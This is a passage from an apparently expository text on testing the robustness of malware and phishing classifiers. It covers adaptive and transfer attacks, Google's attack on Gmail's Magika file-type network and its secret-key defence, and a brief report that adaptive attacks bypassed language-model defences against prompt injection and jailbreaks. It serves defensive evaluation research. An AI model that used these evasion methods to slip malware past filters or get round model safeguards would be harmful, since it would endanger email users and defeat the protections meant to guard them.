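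Chrome's older phishing filter shows how easily PGD can fail against a classifier that is still vulnerable. The filter converts a weighted sum $L$ to a score of $e^L/(1+e^L)$ and flags a page if $L$ is at least 0. If Google multiplied every weight by 100, every page would get the same verdict as before, because $L$ would keep its sign. But a page with $L=0.4$ would now have $L=40$, and its score would be so close to 1 that a computer would normally round it to exactly 1 and the gradient to 0. PGD would then fail, even though any change to the page that evaded the filter before would still evade it. A tester who noticed this could fix the attack by using the gradient of $L$ instead of the gradient of the score.

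One sign of this problem is a limited-knowledge attack that beats the white-box attack. A fully informed attacker can always ignore what he knows and run the weaker attacker's method, so his best result can't be worse. Athalye and colleagues found this sign in the designers' own results for a defence called thermometer encoding, which represents each pixel as a row of ones and zeros. Combined with adversarial training, the defence appeared to keep 80% accuracy under a white-box attack, but a transfer attack had reduced accuracy to 67%. A better white-box attack then reduced it to 30%, below the 47% that adversarial training kept without the encoding.

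Any failure is also suspicious when an attack has no limit on how much it can change the input. Such an attack could replace the input with one from another class, so a failure must be the attack's fault. Pintor and colleagues tried this on six image models that their designers had published as robust. For every model, the unlimited attack failed on at least two of the ten images, so the models' reported robustness may be too high. To test a malware detector this way, the tester has to temporarily drop the requirement that the program still do harm, because otherwise there may be no evasive version to find.

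The attack may also have stopped too early. Pintor and colleagues re-tested a group of networks that appeared to be 48% accurate after a PGD attack with 10 steps. With 100 steps, accuracy fell to zero. Carlini and colleagues suggest doubling the number of steps and checking that the result doesn't change. Other warning signs are a one-step attack that beats a many-step one, and random changes to the input that succeed where the gradient attack failed.

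Pintor and colleagues turned several of these signs into automatic checks, and also found an error in widely used attack software. PGD sometimes found a version of the input that evaded the classifier, but kept altering it and returned a later version that didn't. The libraries with this error included CleverHans, Foolbox and the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox, the three that CERT had recommended to developers after the Cylance bypass.

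Pintor and colleagues found the same problem when they repeated an earlier attack on MalConv, a neural network that reads the raw bytes of Windows programs. MalConv still detected 26 of 100 altered files, but for 12 of those 26 the attack had found an evasive version and discarded it. Counting those 12 as successful attacks would leave at most 14 detected. The automatic checks can find only known errors, and Pintor and colleagues warn that a test that triggers none of the checks doesn't prove a model robust.

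### How published defences fared in later tests

Athalye and colleagues studied nine defences accepted at a leading machine-learning conference in 2018, all presented as robust to white-box attack. Seven relied on hidden gradients. They developed new attacks that defeated six of these seven completely and one partly. They couldn't refute the robustness claims for the other two, which used forms of adversarial training.

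Tramèr and colleagues estimate that the share of defence papers that included adaptive attacks rose from almost none in 2017 to a third in 2018 and nearly all by 2020. They re-tested 13 recent defences, most of which had already been through some form of adaptive test, and substantially reduced the accuracy of every one. Many designers had reused an attack that had beaten an earlier defence without adapting it to their own, even though the techniques needed for a better test were already well known.

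*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) reported the same pattern for language-model defences against prompt injection and against jailbreaks (attempts to get a model to produce harmful material). Its attacks bypassed 12 recent defences, most of them more than 90% of the time. The original papers for most of these defences had reported attack success rates near zero.

Tramèr and colleagues chose defences that illustrated different ideas, so breaking all of them doesn't mean every defence would fail. Most of the earlier defences were also for images, and none of the three studies focused on malware. But the designers' own tests were often wrong by a wide margin, even when the designers had tried to attack their own work. It makes sense for a company to have someone else run the attack, with enough time to revise it several times.

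### What the result bounds

Suppose a detector catches 950 of 1,000 malware files before any attack, 300 after a first white-box attack, and 40 after an adaptive attack. The detector is the same throughout, so its robustness was at most 4% all along, and the first attack's result of 30% was a looser upper bound.

The tester can often tighten the limit further by counting a file as lost if any attack got it past the classifier. Carlini and colleagues recommend this per-file count over reporting each attack's average. If the first attack succeeded on 10 of the 40 files that survived the adaptive one, only 30 files survived both, and the limit drops to 3%. The first attack alone would have been enough to refute a developer's claim of 80%.

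Nobody has shown that those 30 files are safe, because a better attack might get all of them through. A lower bound on robustness requires a proof, called a certificate, that no allowed change to a file will evade the detector. If a verification program certifies 5 of the 30, the detector's robustness on this set is between 0.5% and 3%, and the other 25 files remain undecided.

For trees, the solver can provide both limits. If the smallest change that evades the detector is 12 units and the attacker may change only 10, the file is safe from that attacker. *Verifiable Boosted Tree Ensembles* (2024) explains that exact verification becomes impractical for large ensembles. Faster approximate methods can still certify a file because they never overestimate the smallest change that evades the detector, but they may underestimate it and report a possible evasion where there isn't one.

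Certificates for neural networks usually require a model designed with the proof in mind, and Carlini and colleagues noted in 2019 that the best uncertified defences often had far higher estimated robustness than certified ones. A certificate also covers only the files that someone has checked, so certifying 5 files out of 1,000 doesn't guarantee anything about new malware.

A certificate for feature values also covers real files if the allowed feature changes include everything an attacker could do to a file. A successful attack on feature values lowers the ceiling for real malware only if someone can build a working program with those features. PGD had a 100% success rate against the undefended detector that Li and colleagues tested. That result sets the ceiling at zero for altered feature values, but not necessarily for real malware.

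## A worked case: the file-type classifier in Gmail

Most of the defences that later tests broke were research prototypes, but Google has also published a white-box test of a neural network it was using in Gmail. *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (October 2025) describes how Milad Nasr and nine co-authors, all at Google or Google DeepMind when they did the work, attacked this network, got a malicious file through Gmail, and helped build a replacement.

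### What the network does

Gmail can't run every malware scanner on every attachment, because the best scanners are slow and expensive. It first checks each attachment against signatures of known malware, then identifies the file's type and sends the file to a scanner that specialises in that type. Magika, a small neural network, is one of the tools that identify the type.

*Magika* (Fratantonio, Invernizzi and colleagues, 2024) describes the classifier, which reads only 512 bytes from each of the beginning, middle and end of a file, however long the file is. Magika then gives a probability for each of 113 file types. If the most likely type doesn't reach a minimum probability, it returns a generic label such as "unknown". It labels about 99% of test files correctly and takes about six milliseconds per file when it processes files in bulk.

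Magika doesn't decide whether a file is malicious, so it isn't a security classifier in its own right, but an attacker can still evade it by getting it to give the wrong type. If it labels a malicious PDF as a Windows program, the file may go to a scanner that doesn't look for malicious PDFs. The attacker then avoids the harder job of fooling the PDF scanner.

Fratantonio and colleagues had anticipated this, writing that because the model was public, attackers might make small changes to a file that caused Magika to get its type wrong. They thought doing this without breaking the file might be difficult, and that making Magika resist such attacks would take significant work. Gmail used Magika anyway, alongside older type detectors, because it was more accurate on many types. The researchers estimated that every day Magika sent Microsoft Office malware scanners several million files that those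 scanners would not otherwise have scanned.

Google had released Magika's weights in early 2024. Nasr's team suspected that Gmail was running the same ones, and confirmed it by sending files through Gmail and comparing its behaviour with the public version's. An attacker could therefore get full knowledge of the classifier by downloading the weights, without a leak, debugger or surrogate model.

### Thirteen bytes

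The team first attacked Magika without requiring that the altered files still open. They used 1,130 files, ten of each type. At each step, the attack used the gradient to estimate which bytes most influenced the label, tried replacements for them, and kept the one that worked best. Changing fewer than three bytes was enough to make Magika mislabel more than half of the files, and changing five was enough for 90%.

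Many of those files would no longer have worked, since a wrong byte in a header can make a file unreadable. The second test therefore allowed changes only to bytes that the software opening the file ignores, such as those in a comment. It covered seven formats: PDF, ZIP, Word, Excel, Linux programs, PNG images and JavaScript. The attack fooled Magika on 90% of these files by changing 13 bytes, and on all of them when it could change more. Word and Excel files needed the most changes.

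Thirteen bytes is less than 1% of the 1,536 that Magika reads, and a much smaller fraction of a file several megabytes long. Needing to change so few bytes shows how fragile the network was, but an attacker has no particular reason to stop at 13. Nobody looks at the bytes in a comment, and an attacker can arrange files in most common binary formats to leave more than 1,000 of the first 2,048 bytes free. The team acknowledge that byte counts don't fully capture an attacker's effort and use them mainly to compare defences.

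They also designed the changes to preserve each file's function, but didn't check this exhaustively. They confirmed that the malware files used in the Gmail demonstration still did their damage, but didn't confirm this for other malware.

### One message through Gmail

The researchers altered a malicious PDF so that Magika no longer labelled it as a PDF. With permission from the Gmail team, they sent it from one of their own accounts to another, and Gmail delivered it.

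The demonstration depended on several conditions. Gmail appears to send any file whose name ends in ".pdf" to its PDF scanner, however Magika classifies it, so the researchers removed the extension. They chose a PDF that popular antivirus scanners didn't detect, because otherwise the signature check might have caught it. They had to fool the older type detectors as well. The recipient also has to open a file with no extension. It opened normally in the PDF viewer on Ubuntu 22, but on other systems the attacker might have to persuade the victim to restore the extension.

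The 90% figure is the rate at which the attack fooled Magika, not the share of malware that would get through Gmail. The two are easy to confuse because the study's abstract mentions the figure and the delivery through Gmail in the same sentence. One success against Gmail as a whole proves that the route existed but doesn't give a rate.

### Keeping the new weights private

The researchers wanted to make attacks on Magika difficult enough that it would no longer be the weakest part of Gmail's defences. They didn't try to make it withstand an attacker with full knowledge, which they considered an unsolved problem. They therefore assumed that Google would keep the production weights private from then on, and tested each defence against transfer attacks. Their simulated attacker knew Magika's design and how Google had trained it, and could collect similar data.

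That last assumption is more realistic for Magika than for most malware detectors, because Magika's training files came from GitHub and VirusTotal, a malware-scanning service. The team collected 20 million files from the same two sources to train their surrogates.

The simplest defence was to retrain Magika from a different random starting point and keep the result private. An attack developed on one surrogate succeeded 35% of the time with ten changed bytes, far less often than the white-box attack. But the attacker can train several surrogates and look for changes that fool all of them. Even one extra surrogate noticeably improved the attack, and with enough of them it worked almost as well as an attack on the real weights. Google could also give the private version a different architecture. This made a single surrogate less useful, but using a varied set of surrogates restored some of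 the attack's success.

Another defence shifted each of the three segments Magika reads by a secret amount of up to a few hundred bytes. A single surrogate did much worse against this, but an attacker who trained up to 4,096 of them, each based on a separate guess at the shifts, succeeded more than 90% of the time. The attacker could also save computing time by sending in test files, watching how the labels changed to narrow down the likely shifts, and training surrogates only for those.

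### Hardening the model

The team next tried adversarial training. During training, they altered files to fool the public model and taught the private model to label those files correctly. This helped against attacks that changed no more bytes than the training had allowed. Attacks that changed more bytes again succeeded almost every time.

It also made Magika less accurate on unaltered files. Accuracy fell from 99% to 97% when training allowed ten changed bytes, and below 90% when it allowed 15. Gmail's attachment scanner handles hundreds of billions of files a week. If those files resembled the test files, the two-point drop would add about two billion mistakes per 100 billion files. The protection would also shrink over time, because an attacker could train surrogates in the same way.

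A more unusual idea was to leave the private model alone and change the public one. Because transfer attacks need the two models' gradients to line up, the team retrained the public model so that its gradients pointed elsewhere. They minimised

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{label}} + \lambda\, C_s.$$

The first term is the public model's ordinary training loss, which keeps that model accurate. $C_s$ is the cosine of the angle between the two models' gradients, and $\lambda$ sets how much weight the angle gets.

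The public model stayed about as accurate as before, and attacks developed on it transferred less well. But an attacker who knew about the procedure could apply it to the public model to produce new surrogates. As the attacker trained more surrogates, the number of bytes they had to change fell sharply.

### Scrambling the bytes with a secret key

Google chose a defence that combines secret preprocessing with making the two models' gradients differ. It uses a step from the Advanced Encryption Standard (AES), a widely used cipher that scrambles data in blocks of 16 bytes under a secret key. The software splits the 1,536 bytes into 96 blocks, scrambles each one, and gives the result to a network trained on bytes scrambled with the same key.

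Full AES repeats its scrambling step for at least ten rounds, after which the output looks random to anyone without the key. A network could learn very little about file types from that, so the team used only one round. They also scrambled each block separately, so the same 16 bytes always give the same result, and patterns typical of a file type survive in an altered form that the network can learn. Accuracy dropped significantly as they added rounds, and it also dropped when they made each block depend on the one before. One round adds less than a microsecond per file.

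An attacker can't cover all the AES keys with surrogate models, as he could the secret shifts, because there are far too many keys. In the team's test, the attacker trained 512 surrogates, each with its own key, and looked for changes that fooled all of them at once. Even with 50 changed bytes, he succeeded only 20% of the time.

Training 512 surrogates takes a lot of computing time but is feasible. Fratantonio and colleagues needed 6 days and 21 hours to train Magika on one consumer graphics card. At that rate, training 512 models would take more than nine years on one card, or about 35 days on 100 cards. Magika was very accurate after the first few of its 30 passes through the data, so an attacker who accepted slightly worse surrogates could probably finish much sooner.

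The 20% may also understate the danger. An attacker with 50 different malicious files would on average get ten mislabelled, though each would still have to pass Gmail's other checks. The team reported this rate for 50 changed bytes, but the file formats leave room for many more. With enough changes, even random ones fooled the keyed network. The team suggest that some of the successes at high byte counts are ordinary mistakes like these, not evidence that the attack transferred. Even if they are right, a file that Magika mislabels by mistake can still go to the wrong scanner.

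A more inventive transfer attack might also do better. All 512 surrogates shared the same basic recipe and differed in their keys, random starting points and samples of the data. Rusu and colleagues attacked their own keyed image classifier far more effectively once they used a more varied set of surrogates. *Block-wise Image Transformation with Secret Key for Adversarially Robust Defense* reported that its defence withstood attacks that averaged over 30 guessed keys, but Rusu and colleagues later broke a version of it.

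### Whether the key is a good secret

A secret should be easy to replace and impossible to extract by querying. The AES key meets the first condition reasonably well. Google can generate a new key instantly, but it then has to train a new network to go with it, which took about a week on the original hardware. Fratantonio and colleagues say retraining isn't a concern because Google can automate it. Google could also train a few spare networks with other keys in advance and switch to one after a leak.

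A leak of the key alone would probably do limited damage. The attacker could train surrogates with the right key, leaving Gmail with roughly the protection it had from private retrained weights. If the weights leaked too, the attacker could target the network directly. The team state that an attacker with full access to the system could still succeed.

It is harder to say whether the key meets the second condition. The team showed that probing could reveal the secret shifts, but they don't report trying to recover the AES key in a similar way. The strength of AES isn't much reassurance, because one round is far too weak to serve as encryption. Anyone who could compare the bytes before and after scrambling could work out the key quickly. People who send email through Gmail can't see the scrambled bytes, so they would have to infer the key from the labels or from something even less informative.

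Nicholas Carlini, one of the study's ten authors, had earlier criticised another defence for leaving this question open. In *A LLM Assisted Exploitation of AI-Guardian* (2023), he objected that AI-Guardian, an image defence, depended entirely on a secret, yet its designers neither tried to extract the secret through queries nor argued that this would be difficult. Carlini then broke the defence, with a success rate above 90% on each of 100 models. Nobody has shown that Magika's key is equally exposed, but the published evidence doesn't rule it out.

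An attacker may not need the key, because he can run a query attack on the keyed classifier. The team say that attacking the deployed model directly succeeds more often than a transfer attack, and they discuss direct attacks briefly in an appendix. They suggest the attacker could choose changes at random instead of using the gradient, but they don't say how many queries he would need.

In the appendix, the gradient attack improved as it tried more candidates at each step, up to about 8,192. An attacker who tried that many for each of 13 changes would make about 106,000 queries, and might need many more without a gradient to suggest candidates. Each query to Gmail also requires sending a message and seeing whether it arrives, and the result is probably as hard to interpret as Facebook's response to a test post. Gmail's poor feedback and sending limits probably protect it from query attacks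 more than the key does.

*Sitatapatra* (2019), an earlier keyed defence for image classifiers, similarly concedes that an opponent who can observe a protected system's inputs and outputs can still construct an attack on it, but the attack shouldn't carry over to a system with a different key. This helps a manufacturer whose products use many different keys, but it helps less for an email service that runs the same network for everyone, because one file that fools the network can be sent to any number of users.

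### Finding the hole and choosing the repair

One important point in favor of white-box testing here is that it measured how many bytes it took to fool Magika. Google's own engineers had warned that the classifier might be easy to fool, but they hadn't said whether that would take 13 bytes or 13,000. Google changed its system as a result of the test. If the testers had assumed that the attacker had only one surrogate model, they would have reported a 35% success rate at ten bytes, even though the real weights were available to anyone.

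A white-box test couldn't have shown which repair to choose. An attacker with the weights could still evade the network after retraining, secret shifts or scrambling, and adversarial training stopped working once the attacker changed more bytes than it had prepared for. The researchers could rank these options only by assuming the attacker knew less. If Google had insisted on a classifier that withstood an attacker with full knowledge, it would have had to do without Magika, and several million Office files a day might again have missed the right scanner. The older type detectors aren't a safe substitute, because even an added space can mislead some of them.

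The researchers also offer Magika as an exception to the claim that real attackers don't compute gradients. They argue that hiding malware from a specialised scanner takes a lot of work, whereas standard methods were enough to fool the network that chose the scanner. That is plausible, but they didn't measure how long either job would take a criminal, and they don't report any criminal using their method. They also don't give figures for the other parts of Gmail's pipeline, so outsiders can't tell whether Magika is still the weakest part.

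### Since the repair

Google deployed the keyed version before the study came out, so the public weights no longer match the ones in Gmail. That an attacker knows everything about Gmail's version of Magika is now an assumption rather than a fact, as it is for most products that run on a company's servers.

Google's *Announcing Magika 1.0* (2025), published on 6 November, describes support for more than 200 file types and a faster engine but doesn't discuss evasion. The project's page, Google's *Magika*, still lists Gmail, Google Drive and Safe Browsing among the services that use the tool but doesn't mention the key. Researchers have compared the accuracy of new file-type detectors with Magika's, including in *MimeLens* (2026), which identifies file fragments, and *Fast And Accurate Text Content File Type Identification* (2026).

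No outside group appears to have published an attack on the keyed version. The team released the code for the defence, so an outsider could test it by training a keyed copy of the classifier, hiding the key from a colleague, and counting how many queries the colleague needs to evade the classifier.

Criminals certainly want to disguise file types. Lake (2026), in *The Video That Plays You*, examined a malware kit that hides its payload in a fake MP4 video, which can pass file-type checks. The kit isn't evidence of an attack on Magika, and an attacker can fool a simpler check without using a gradient.

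## What a white-box result says about likelier attacks

Google now keeps Magika's production weights private, so attackers trying to get malware through Gmail have to work without them. Many attackers are in this position, and a company that pays for a white-box test usually hopes the result will cover them too. Carlini and colleagues hold that a white-box evaluation implies robustness to attackers who don't know the model, while a test against uninformed attackers implies nothing about informed ones. This is true of an ideal test, but in practice the tester's attack may be too weak, or real attackers may make changes that the tester ruled out.

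### Why more knowledge can't hurt the attacker

As before, $S(x)$ contains the allowed versions of a malicious file $x$. An attacker who knows little about the classifier may use a surrogate model, send queries or simply guess, but in the end he submits some version $x_A$ from this set. Its loss can't be higher than the highest loss in the set, so

$$L(f(x_A),y)\;\le\;\max_{x'\in S(x)}L(f(x'),y).$$

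The right-hand side is what an attacker with full knowledge and an optimal attack achieves on the same file. Averaging both sides over all malicious files gives the same inequality for the whole test. If the optimal attack gets 200 of 1,000 files through, no attacker restricted to the same changes can get more than 200 through. The inequality also holds for attackers who make several attempts, provided the tester counts a file as lost when any version of it gets through. If the classifier uses fresh randomness, the informed attacker must get at least as many attempts as the uninformed one.

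Testers rarely know how many files an optimal attack would get through. Call that number $W$, and let $T$ and $R$ be the numbers that the tester's attack and a real attacker get through. If all three attacks are limited to the changes in $S(x)$, then $T\le W$ and $R\le W$, but $R$ can still be larger than $T$. With $W=600$, the tester might find 200 evasions while a real attacker who knows less but searches better finds 350. A certificate avoids this problem because it puts an upper bound on $W$. But if the real attacker can make changes outside $S(x)$, $R$ can be larger than $W$.

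### When the tester's attack is too weak

McFadden and colleagues measured how much the choice of attack matters when the attacker's knowledge and allowed changes stay the same. They hardened seven Android malware detectors over 15 rounds, each time attacking the detector, adding the successful evasions to its training data and retraining it. They did this separately with APG, which greedily adds the pieces of harmless code that lower the score most, and with a white-box version of their own attack, REPLICANT. Then they ran both attacks against every hardened detector.

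After a detector called DRMD was hardened with APG, APG got only 12.2% of malware past it, while REPLICANT got 86.4% past. Both attacks had access to the detector's scores and to the same pieces of code. A company that had tested only with APG would have concluded that a fully informed attacker fails about seven times in eight. Across all seven detectors, APG succeeded 35.6% of the time and REPLICANT 62.4%. McFadden and colleagues explain that a greedy attack keeps returning to a few pieces of code, so the detector learns to resist little besides those.

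Hardening with REPLICANT worked better, cutting REPLICANT's success rate to 9.9% and APG's to 16.3%. But on one of the seven detectors, APG still succeeded 51.2% of the time, compared with 18.2% for REPLICANT, so the attack that is stronger on average can be weaker against a particular detector. Carlini and colleagues warn against testing only with the attack used in training, even if it was the strongest available, because the detector has adapted to it.

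The hardening also lowered the detectors' average F1 score, which combines the share of malware caught with the share of alarms that are correct. In the first month of use, the score fell from 80.4 to 74.8 with REPLICANT and to 77.3 with APG.

### Full knowledge with narrow changes

In *Efficient Adversarial Malware Defense via Trust-Based Raw Override and Confidence-Adaptive Bit-Depth Reduction*, Chaudhary and Doppalpudi (2025) defend a neural network that reads 2,381 features of a Windows file. When the network is unsure about a file, their defence gives more weight to a second model and rounds the features more coarsely. They assume the attacker knows the architecture, the parameters and the defence, and call this a worst case.

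The attacker's changes, however, have to satisfy $\|\delta\|_p\le\epsilon$, where $\delta$ is the change in the feature values, $\|\delta\|_p$ measures its size, and $\epsilon$ is the limit. Chaudhary and Doppalpudi say they chose the limit so that the malware keeps working, but a limit on size can't ensure that. Removing one function that the malware needs may change the features only slightly and still break the program. Skylight got malware past Cylance by appending a large block of text from a video game, which can change the features a lot without breaking anything. Full knowledge with a narrow set of allowed changes is therefore not a worst case, because an attacker who knows nothing about the parameters may still be free to make the larger change.

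The defence reduced the average success rate of the attacks from 72.3% to 34.4%, while accuracy on unaltered files fell only from 91.4% to 91.0%. Classifying a file took 1.76 times as much computation. The white-box figure may also understate how often an attacker could succeed, even within the test's narrow limits. An attack adapted to the defence succeeded 31.5% of the time, less often than ordinary PGD at 35.2%, which is a common sign that the adapted attack needs more work. Chaudhary and Doppalpudi also tried attacks that respect the Windows file format, which succeeded 24.9% of the time overall. They checked the structure of the altered files but don't report running them.

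McFadden and colleagues isolated the effect of the allowed changes by hardening detectors against REPLICANT with only half of the available pieces of code. The attacker had full knowledge of the detector throughout. He succeeded 8.7% of the time with the same half, and 91.3% of the time once they had given him all the missing pieces, a tenth of the full set at a time. A tester who had stopped at the first figure would have had a white-box result that looked sound, even though almost any attacker with a bigger collection of harmless code could probably beat the detector.

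An attacker can also switch to a different kind of attack. In *Adversarial Robustness Is Not Zero-Day Generalization*, Zaro (2026) tested four network intrusion detectors against both altered versions of known attacks and attacks missing from their training data. Each detector was set to raise false alarms on about 1% of harmless traffic. In the first test, Zaro altered known attacks by changing 42 features that an attacker controls, such as packet size and timing, by at most about a factor of two for a typical feature. In the second, Zaro left one family of attacks out of the training data, retrained the detector, and measured how much of that family it caught.

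The detectors caught between 90.9% and 99.7% of the altered attacks. On average, a random forest caught 76.2% of attacks from unfamiliar families, XGBoost, another tree-based model, caught 40.2%, and the two neural networks caught 25.8% and 22.8%. Zaro confirmed the tree-based models' scores with an exact solver, so a weak test attack doesn't explain the gap for those models. They were practically tied on altered attacks but 36 percentage points apart on unfamiliar families. Zaro had planned to use altered attacks as a substitute for new ones, and added the unfamiliar families only to check that the substitute worked.

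### Whether hardening carries over

Hardening a detector against realistic attacks is slow because it requires altered files that still run. *On The Empirical Effectiveness of Unrealistic Adversarial Hardening Against Realistic Adversarial Attacks* (Dyrmishi, Ghamizi and colleagues, 2022) investigated whether faster, artificial attacks could replace them. For Windows malware, the artificial attack PGD took 0.002 seconds per example. AIMED, which alters the file itself and runs it in an isolated environment to check that it still works, took 45 seconds.

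One copy of each classifier was hardened on artificial attacks and another on realistic ones, then both were tested against realistic attacks. The table gives the share of attacked inputs that each copy classified correctly, for three of the seven datasets.

| Task | No hardening | Artificial attacks | Realistic attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Botnet traffic (Neris) | 0% | 100% | 100% |
| Offensive tweets | 11.6% | 19.2% | 43.2% |
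| Windows malware | 76.3% | 76.8% | 95.2% |

Hardening with artificial examples gave full protection on botnet traffic, even though none of the PGD examples obeyed the basic arithmetic of real traffic. It helped a little on tweets, where the artificial attack inserted typing errors and the realistic one replaced words with synonyms. It did almost nothing on malware, and increasing the number of artificial examples from 1,500 to 6,000 made no difference. Hardening with an attack that respected some of the rules linking features, but didn't produce actual files, worked no better than hardening with PGD.

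Dyrmishi and colleagues traced the difference to the direction in which each attack moved the features. On botnet traffic, the average cosine between the artificial and realistic changes was between 0.88 and 0.97, so the two pointed nearly the same way. Both attacks relied mainly on one feature, the number of bytes sent from a port that botnets often use. On malware the cosine was 0.39, and AIMED also moved the features much further. A developer could compare the directions on a small sample of realistic attacks before generating many artificial ones.

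On malware, hardening left accuracy on unaltered inputs at 90.6% with PGD and raised it to 91.2% with AIMED. On tweets, it lowered that accuracy from 81.0% to 77.1% with typing errors and to 78.5% with synonyms. The 95.2% for malware is probably inflated, because AIMED supplied both the training examples and the test. The tweet result is more convincing in this respect, because hardening against one synonym attack also raised accuracy under a different one, from 18% to 45%.

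Other work on malware found similar limits. *Do You Think You Can Hold Me?* (2022) reports that Android detectors hardened on feature-level attacks failed against attacks that altered the app itself. Hardening on an attack that rewrote an app's code protected against another attack on the same code, but not against every way of altering an app. *How to Train your Antivirus* (2024) found that gradient-based hardening had very limited effect against realistic attacks on a model from a commercial antivirus product.

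Li and colleagues tested whether hardening their Windows detector against one attack also protected it against another. Hardening it with MalGuise, which patches real programs, cut that attack's success rate from 12.9% to 5.1% but left PGD's at 100%. Hardening it with PGD greatly reduced PGD's success rate but left MalGuise's between 10.2% and 15.0%, depending on the version. Given how much the results varied from month to month, that is about where it started. The detector turns each file into an image. PGD shifts every pixel slightly, while MalGuise makes changes in a few places, so resistance to one is a poor guide to resistance to the other.

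### How two detectors can swap ranks

A buyer may not need an exact estimate of the danger if the white-box test at least puts the better detector first. It doesn't always do that. Suppose two detectors each catch the same 100 malicious files before an attack, and testers then count how many get through:

| Attacker | Detector A | Detector B |
|---|---|---|
| Full knowledge, small changes to features | 10 | 90 |
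| Limited knowledge, patches to real files | 40 | 15 |
| Full knowledge, optimal attack, either kind of change | 70 | 95 |

Detector A easily wins the narrow white-box test, but if a company mainly faces people patching real files, A would miss 40 of those files and B only 15. The last row is a true worst case, and A still comes first. It correctly limits the patching attacker to 70 files past A and 95 past B, but these limits are too loose to show which detector he would evade more often. They would show this only if one detector's worst case were lower than the other's loss to the likely attacker. For example, if A's 70 and 40 were both at most 12, A would be the better choice against either attacker.

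Li and colleagues found a reversal of this kind. The version that best resisted strong PGD attacks let through 12.1% of malware under PGD and 10.2% under MalGuise. The version hardened with MalGuise on recent malware let through 100% under PGD but only 5.1% under MalGuise. It also caught more unaltered malware, 70.0% compared with 57.5%. If the MalGuise rates applied to everything each version caught, the first would stop about 52 of every 100 malicious programs altered with MalGuise and the second about 66, mostly because the second detects more malware to begin with. This is a rough estimate, because Li and colleagues attacked only malware that all of their models detected, and the difference between 10.2% and 5.1% is small relative to the monthly variation.

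Each monthly update took about 46 minutes to train for the MalGuise-hardened detector and about 54 for the PGD-hardened one, compared with 14 for the undefended detector. Someone choosing by the white-box result alone would have picked the PGD-hardened detector, even though it took slightly longer to train, missed more ordinary malware and probably did worse against patched files.

### Whether failing a narrow test means failing a realistic one

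Carlini and colleagues accept that a classifier that resists small, size-limited changes may not resist realistic attacks. But they consider it almost certain that a classifier that fails against small changes will also fail under more realistic conditions. If so, a narrow white-box test would still be useful for rejecting bad detectors.

The claim is easiest to defend for images. Someone who can alter every pixel slightly can usually also rotate the picture or cover part of it, so every evasion found in a test limited to small pixel changes is also available to the real attacker. The claim is harder to defend for malware, because a malware author can add megabytes to a file but can't remove the code that steals the passwords. If a detector's only weakness is that its score drops when this code disappears, PGD will evade it every time by removing the code, which a working password stealer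 can't do.

PGD always beat Li and colleagues' undefended detector, while MalGuise seldom did. This is a weaker counterexample than it first seems, because MalGuise is only one attack, and it tried at most 240 modifications per file and could add no more than 5% to the file's size. Li and colleagues think the detector's image network tends to ignore small local changes, which gave the attack little to guide its search. Someone who knew the detector's parameters might find patches that work much more often. MalGuise beat MalConv, a different detector, more than 90% of the time.

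Results from stronger realistic attacks support the claim by Carlini and colleagues. The white-box version of REPLICANT evaded undefended Android detectors 99.9% of the time on average over three years of malware, using only changes that an attacker can make to a real app. Scano and colleagues' white-box attack evaded both of its targets every time, also with real apps. The claim therefore looks sound if it means that a determined and well-informed attacker will find some realistic evasion. It doesn't predict how often a less informed attacker will succeed, and the Windows results show that this rate can be low even for a detector that fails the narrow test completely.

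### Testing one model in a product with several parts

A model that fails a white-box test may be used alongside other defences. In *Windows Malware Detector as a Compound AI System*, Ponte, Demetrio and colleagues (2026) built a three-stage detector modelled on what antivirus companies disclose about their products. It first checks a file against signatures, then one model examines the file without running it, and a second model judges the file's behaviour in an emulator, which imitates a Windows computer. They attacked 37 configurations with altered versions of 700 malicious files. To make these versions, they added content from harmless programs or put extra bytes at the end.

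The attacker had one of four levels of knowledge: either a public surrogate or the product's own file-examining model, with or without knowledge of the signatures. In the most robust configuration, the signatures stopped about 75% of the attacks when he didn't know them, even if he had the exact model. When he knew them, they stopped about 25%. Having every parameter of the model was therefore of limited use to an attacker who kept triggering a signature. A white-box test of the model alone would have missed this, as well as how much of the protection depended on keeping the signatures secret.

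Having several stages doesn't guarantee extra protection either. The fastest configuration to train let the file-examining model declare a file benign without sending it to the emulator, so an attacker who got past the signatures often had to fool only that model. This configuration caught about 96% of unaltered malware with about 1% false alarms, so its ordinary accuracy didn't reveal the weakness. The most robust configuration sent the emulator every file that the earlier stages hadn't flagged, and it averaged more than four seconds per file, roughly ten times as long as most of the others.

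Even the best-informed attacker in this study didn't have full knowledge of the product. Ponte and colleagues developed their attacks against the first two stages and then tested them on all three, so an attack aimed at the whole product would do at least as well. They didn't run one because every query would require running the emulator. At about eight seconds per emulation and up to 500 queries per file, attacking all 700 files in a single configuration could take a month on one machine.

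## When planning for the worst case misdirects effort

To decide what to fix next, a company with a white-box result also needs to know how often anyone will try such an attack and what else its engineers could do with the time. Several critics argue that security researchers have neglected these questions, and that a company that adopted the researchers' priorities would prepare for attacks hardly anyone makes.

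### What phishers did to their pages

Apruzzese and colleagues searched the logs of a commercial phishing detector for signs of computed attacks, in which an algorithm such as PGD works out how to change the input. The detector combines several image classifiers for tasks such as recognising logos and finding login forms. In July 2022 it analysed hundreds of thousands of pages connected with the 40 websites that phishers imitated most. It passed 9,174 of these pages to human analysts because its results were uncertain.

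Two of the researchers went through about 4,600 screenshots, stopping once they had 100 candidates for pages that someone could have altered to fool the model. The rest were merely unlike anything in the training data, for instance because a company had a new logo.

The tricks on the 100 pages were simple. Phishers changed the style of the company's name on 25 pages, blurred the logo on 23 and used cropping on 20. They left out the company's name on 16 pages and the logo on 13. Some pages combined several tricks. Phishers have used blurring and cropping for decades to stop software from reading the text in images. Apruzzese and colleagues concluded that attackers prefer methods like these, which take little effort and are unlikely to involve computing gradients.

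They admit that they can't be certain without asking the attacker, because a phisher could use an algorithm to decide how much to blur a logo and the screenshot would look the same.

The choice of pages is a bigger problem, because the sample would miss the most successful attacks. A strong attack lowers a page's score far below the threshold, as the winners of the 2021 phishing contest did when they got every page under 0.1. A detector that is confident a page is harmless doesn't send it to an analyst. The study is good evidence that many phishers use simple tricks, but it doesn't rule out that others use better ones. The figure of 100 is also not a count of the month's evasion attempts, since the researchers chose in advance to stop there.

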